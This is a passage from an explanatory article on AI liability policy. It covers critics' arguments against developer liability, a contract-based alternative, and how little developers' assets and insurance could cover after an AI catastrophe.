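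Critics of AI liability made their main arguments before this bill appeared. The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach to specific applications of a technology, not to the underlying model. This would exempt frontier developers from liability for much of the harm that their customers' products cause. Ramakrishnan says the idea that developers should owe nothing for misuse is indefensible. Kevin Frazier objects that differing state rules would slow innovation and hurt small developers, and that the norms of AI are still too new for tort law. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) tries to answer his arguments. The bill spares most small companies from differing state laws, but not the large ones. A state that adopted it could apply it to any catastrophe caused by a model that people can use there, even if the damage happened elsewhere. An obvious response would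 be the argument about out-of-state harm that the oil companies made in the Boulder case.

The policy writer Dean Ball makes a more libertarian case in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He points out that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and social media all developed with protection from lawsuits, and fears that ordinary tort law would end the dynamism of American software. He would let AI companies and their business customers divide the risk by contract, and protect the companies from tort claims in return. AI systems might negotiate these contracts, which could have generous terms for a florist, for example, and stricter ones for a hospital.

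This could work well for two businesses that both understand the risk, but an AI agent could also empty the bank account of someone who never signed the contract. Ball proposes that contracts include compensation for such bystanders, though the two companies would have little reason to make it generous. He concedes that his system is not suited to catastrophes, and thinks managers tend to ignore such risks even when they are liable for them.

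### When nobody can pay or sue

The model bill does not require developers to carry insurance, so a victim could win without proving fault and still collect very little. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic's $249 billion would cover about 1.6% of that, and six developers with that much each would cover about 9%. Their shares are worth more than their cash, but the share price would collapse after a disaster.

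The prospect of bankruptcy can even make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a developer awaiting trial over a disaster it caused and can't pay for. With little left to lose, it may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. For a frontier developer, that could mean racing to build a more powerful model.

Insurance can't fill much of the gap. In 2024 Weil told AXRP that the largest policies pay at most around $10 billion, enough for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.1% of the damage from a $300 billion cyberattack.

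Insurers have also started to exclude AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to do so yet. Since January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for many American insurers, has let them exclude injuries and damage involving generative AI from general liability policies. These exclusions are optional and mainly affect businesses that use AI, but victims have more reason to sue the developer if those businesses' insurers won't pay. Anthropic has warned its investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

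Nobody would be left to sue or pay damages after human extinction. Weil proposes punitive damages to charge companies for that risk beforehand, but courts could award them only after a smaller accident. He accepts that they would not deter a company that expects few such accidents, and he is not sure that any politically realistic policy would do much about a danger that comes with so little warning.
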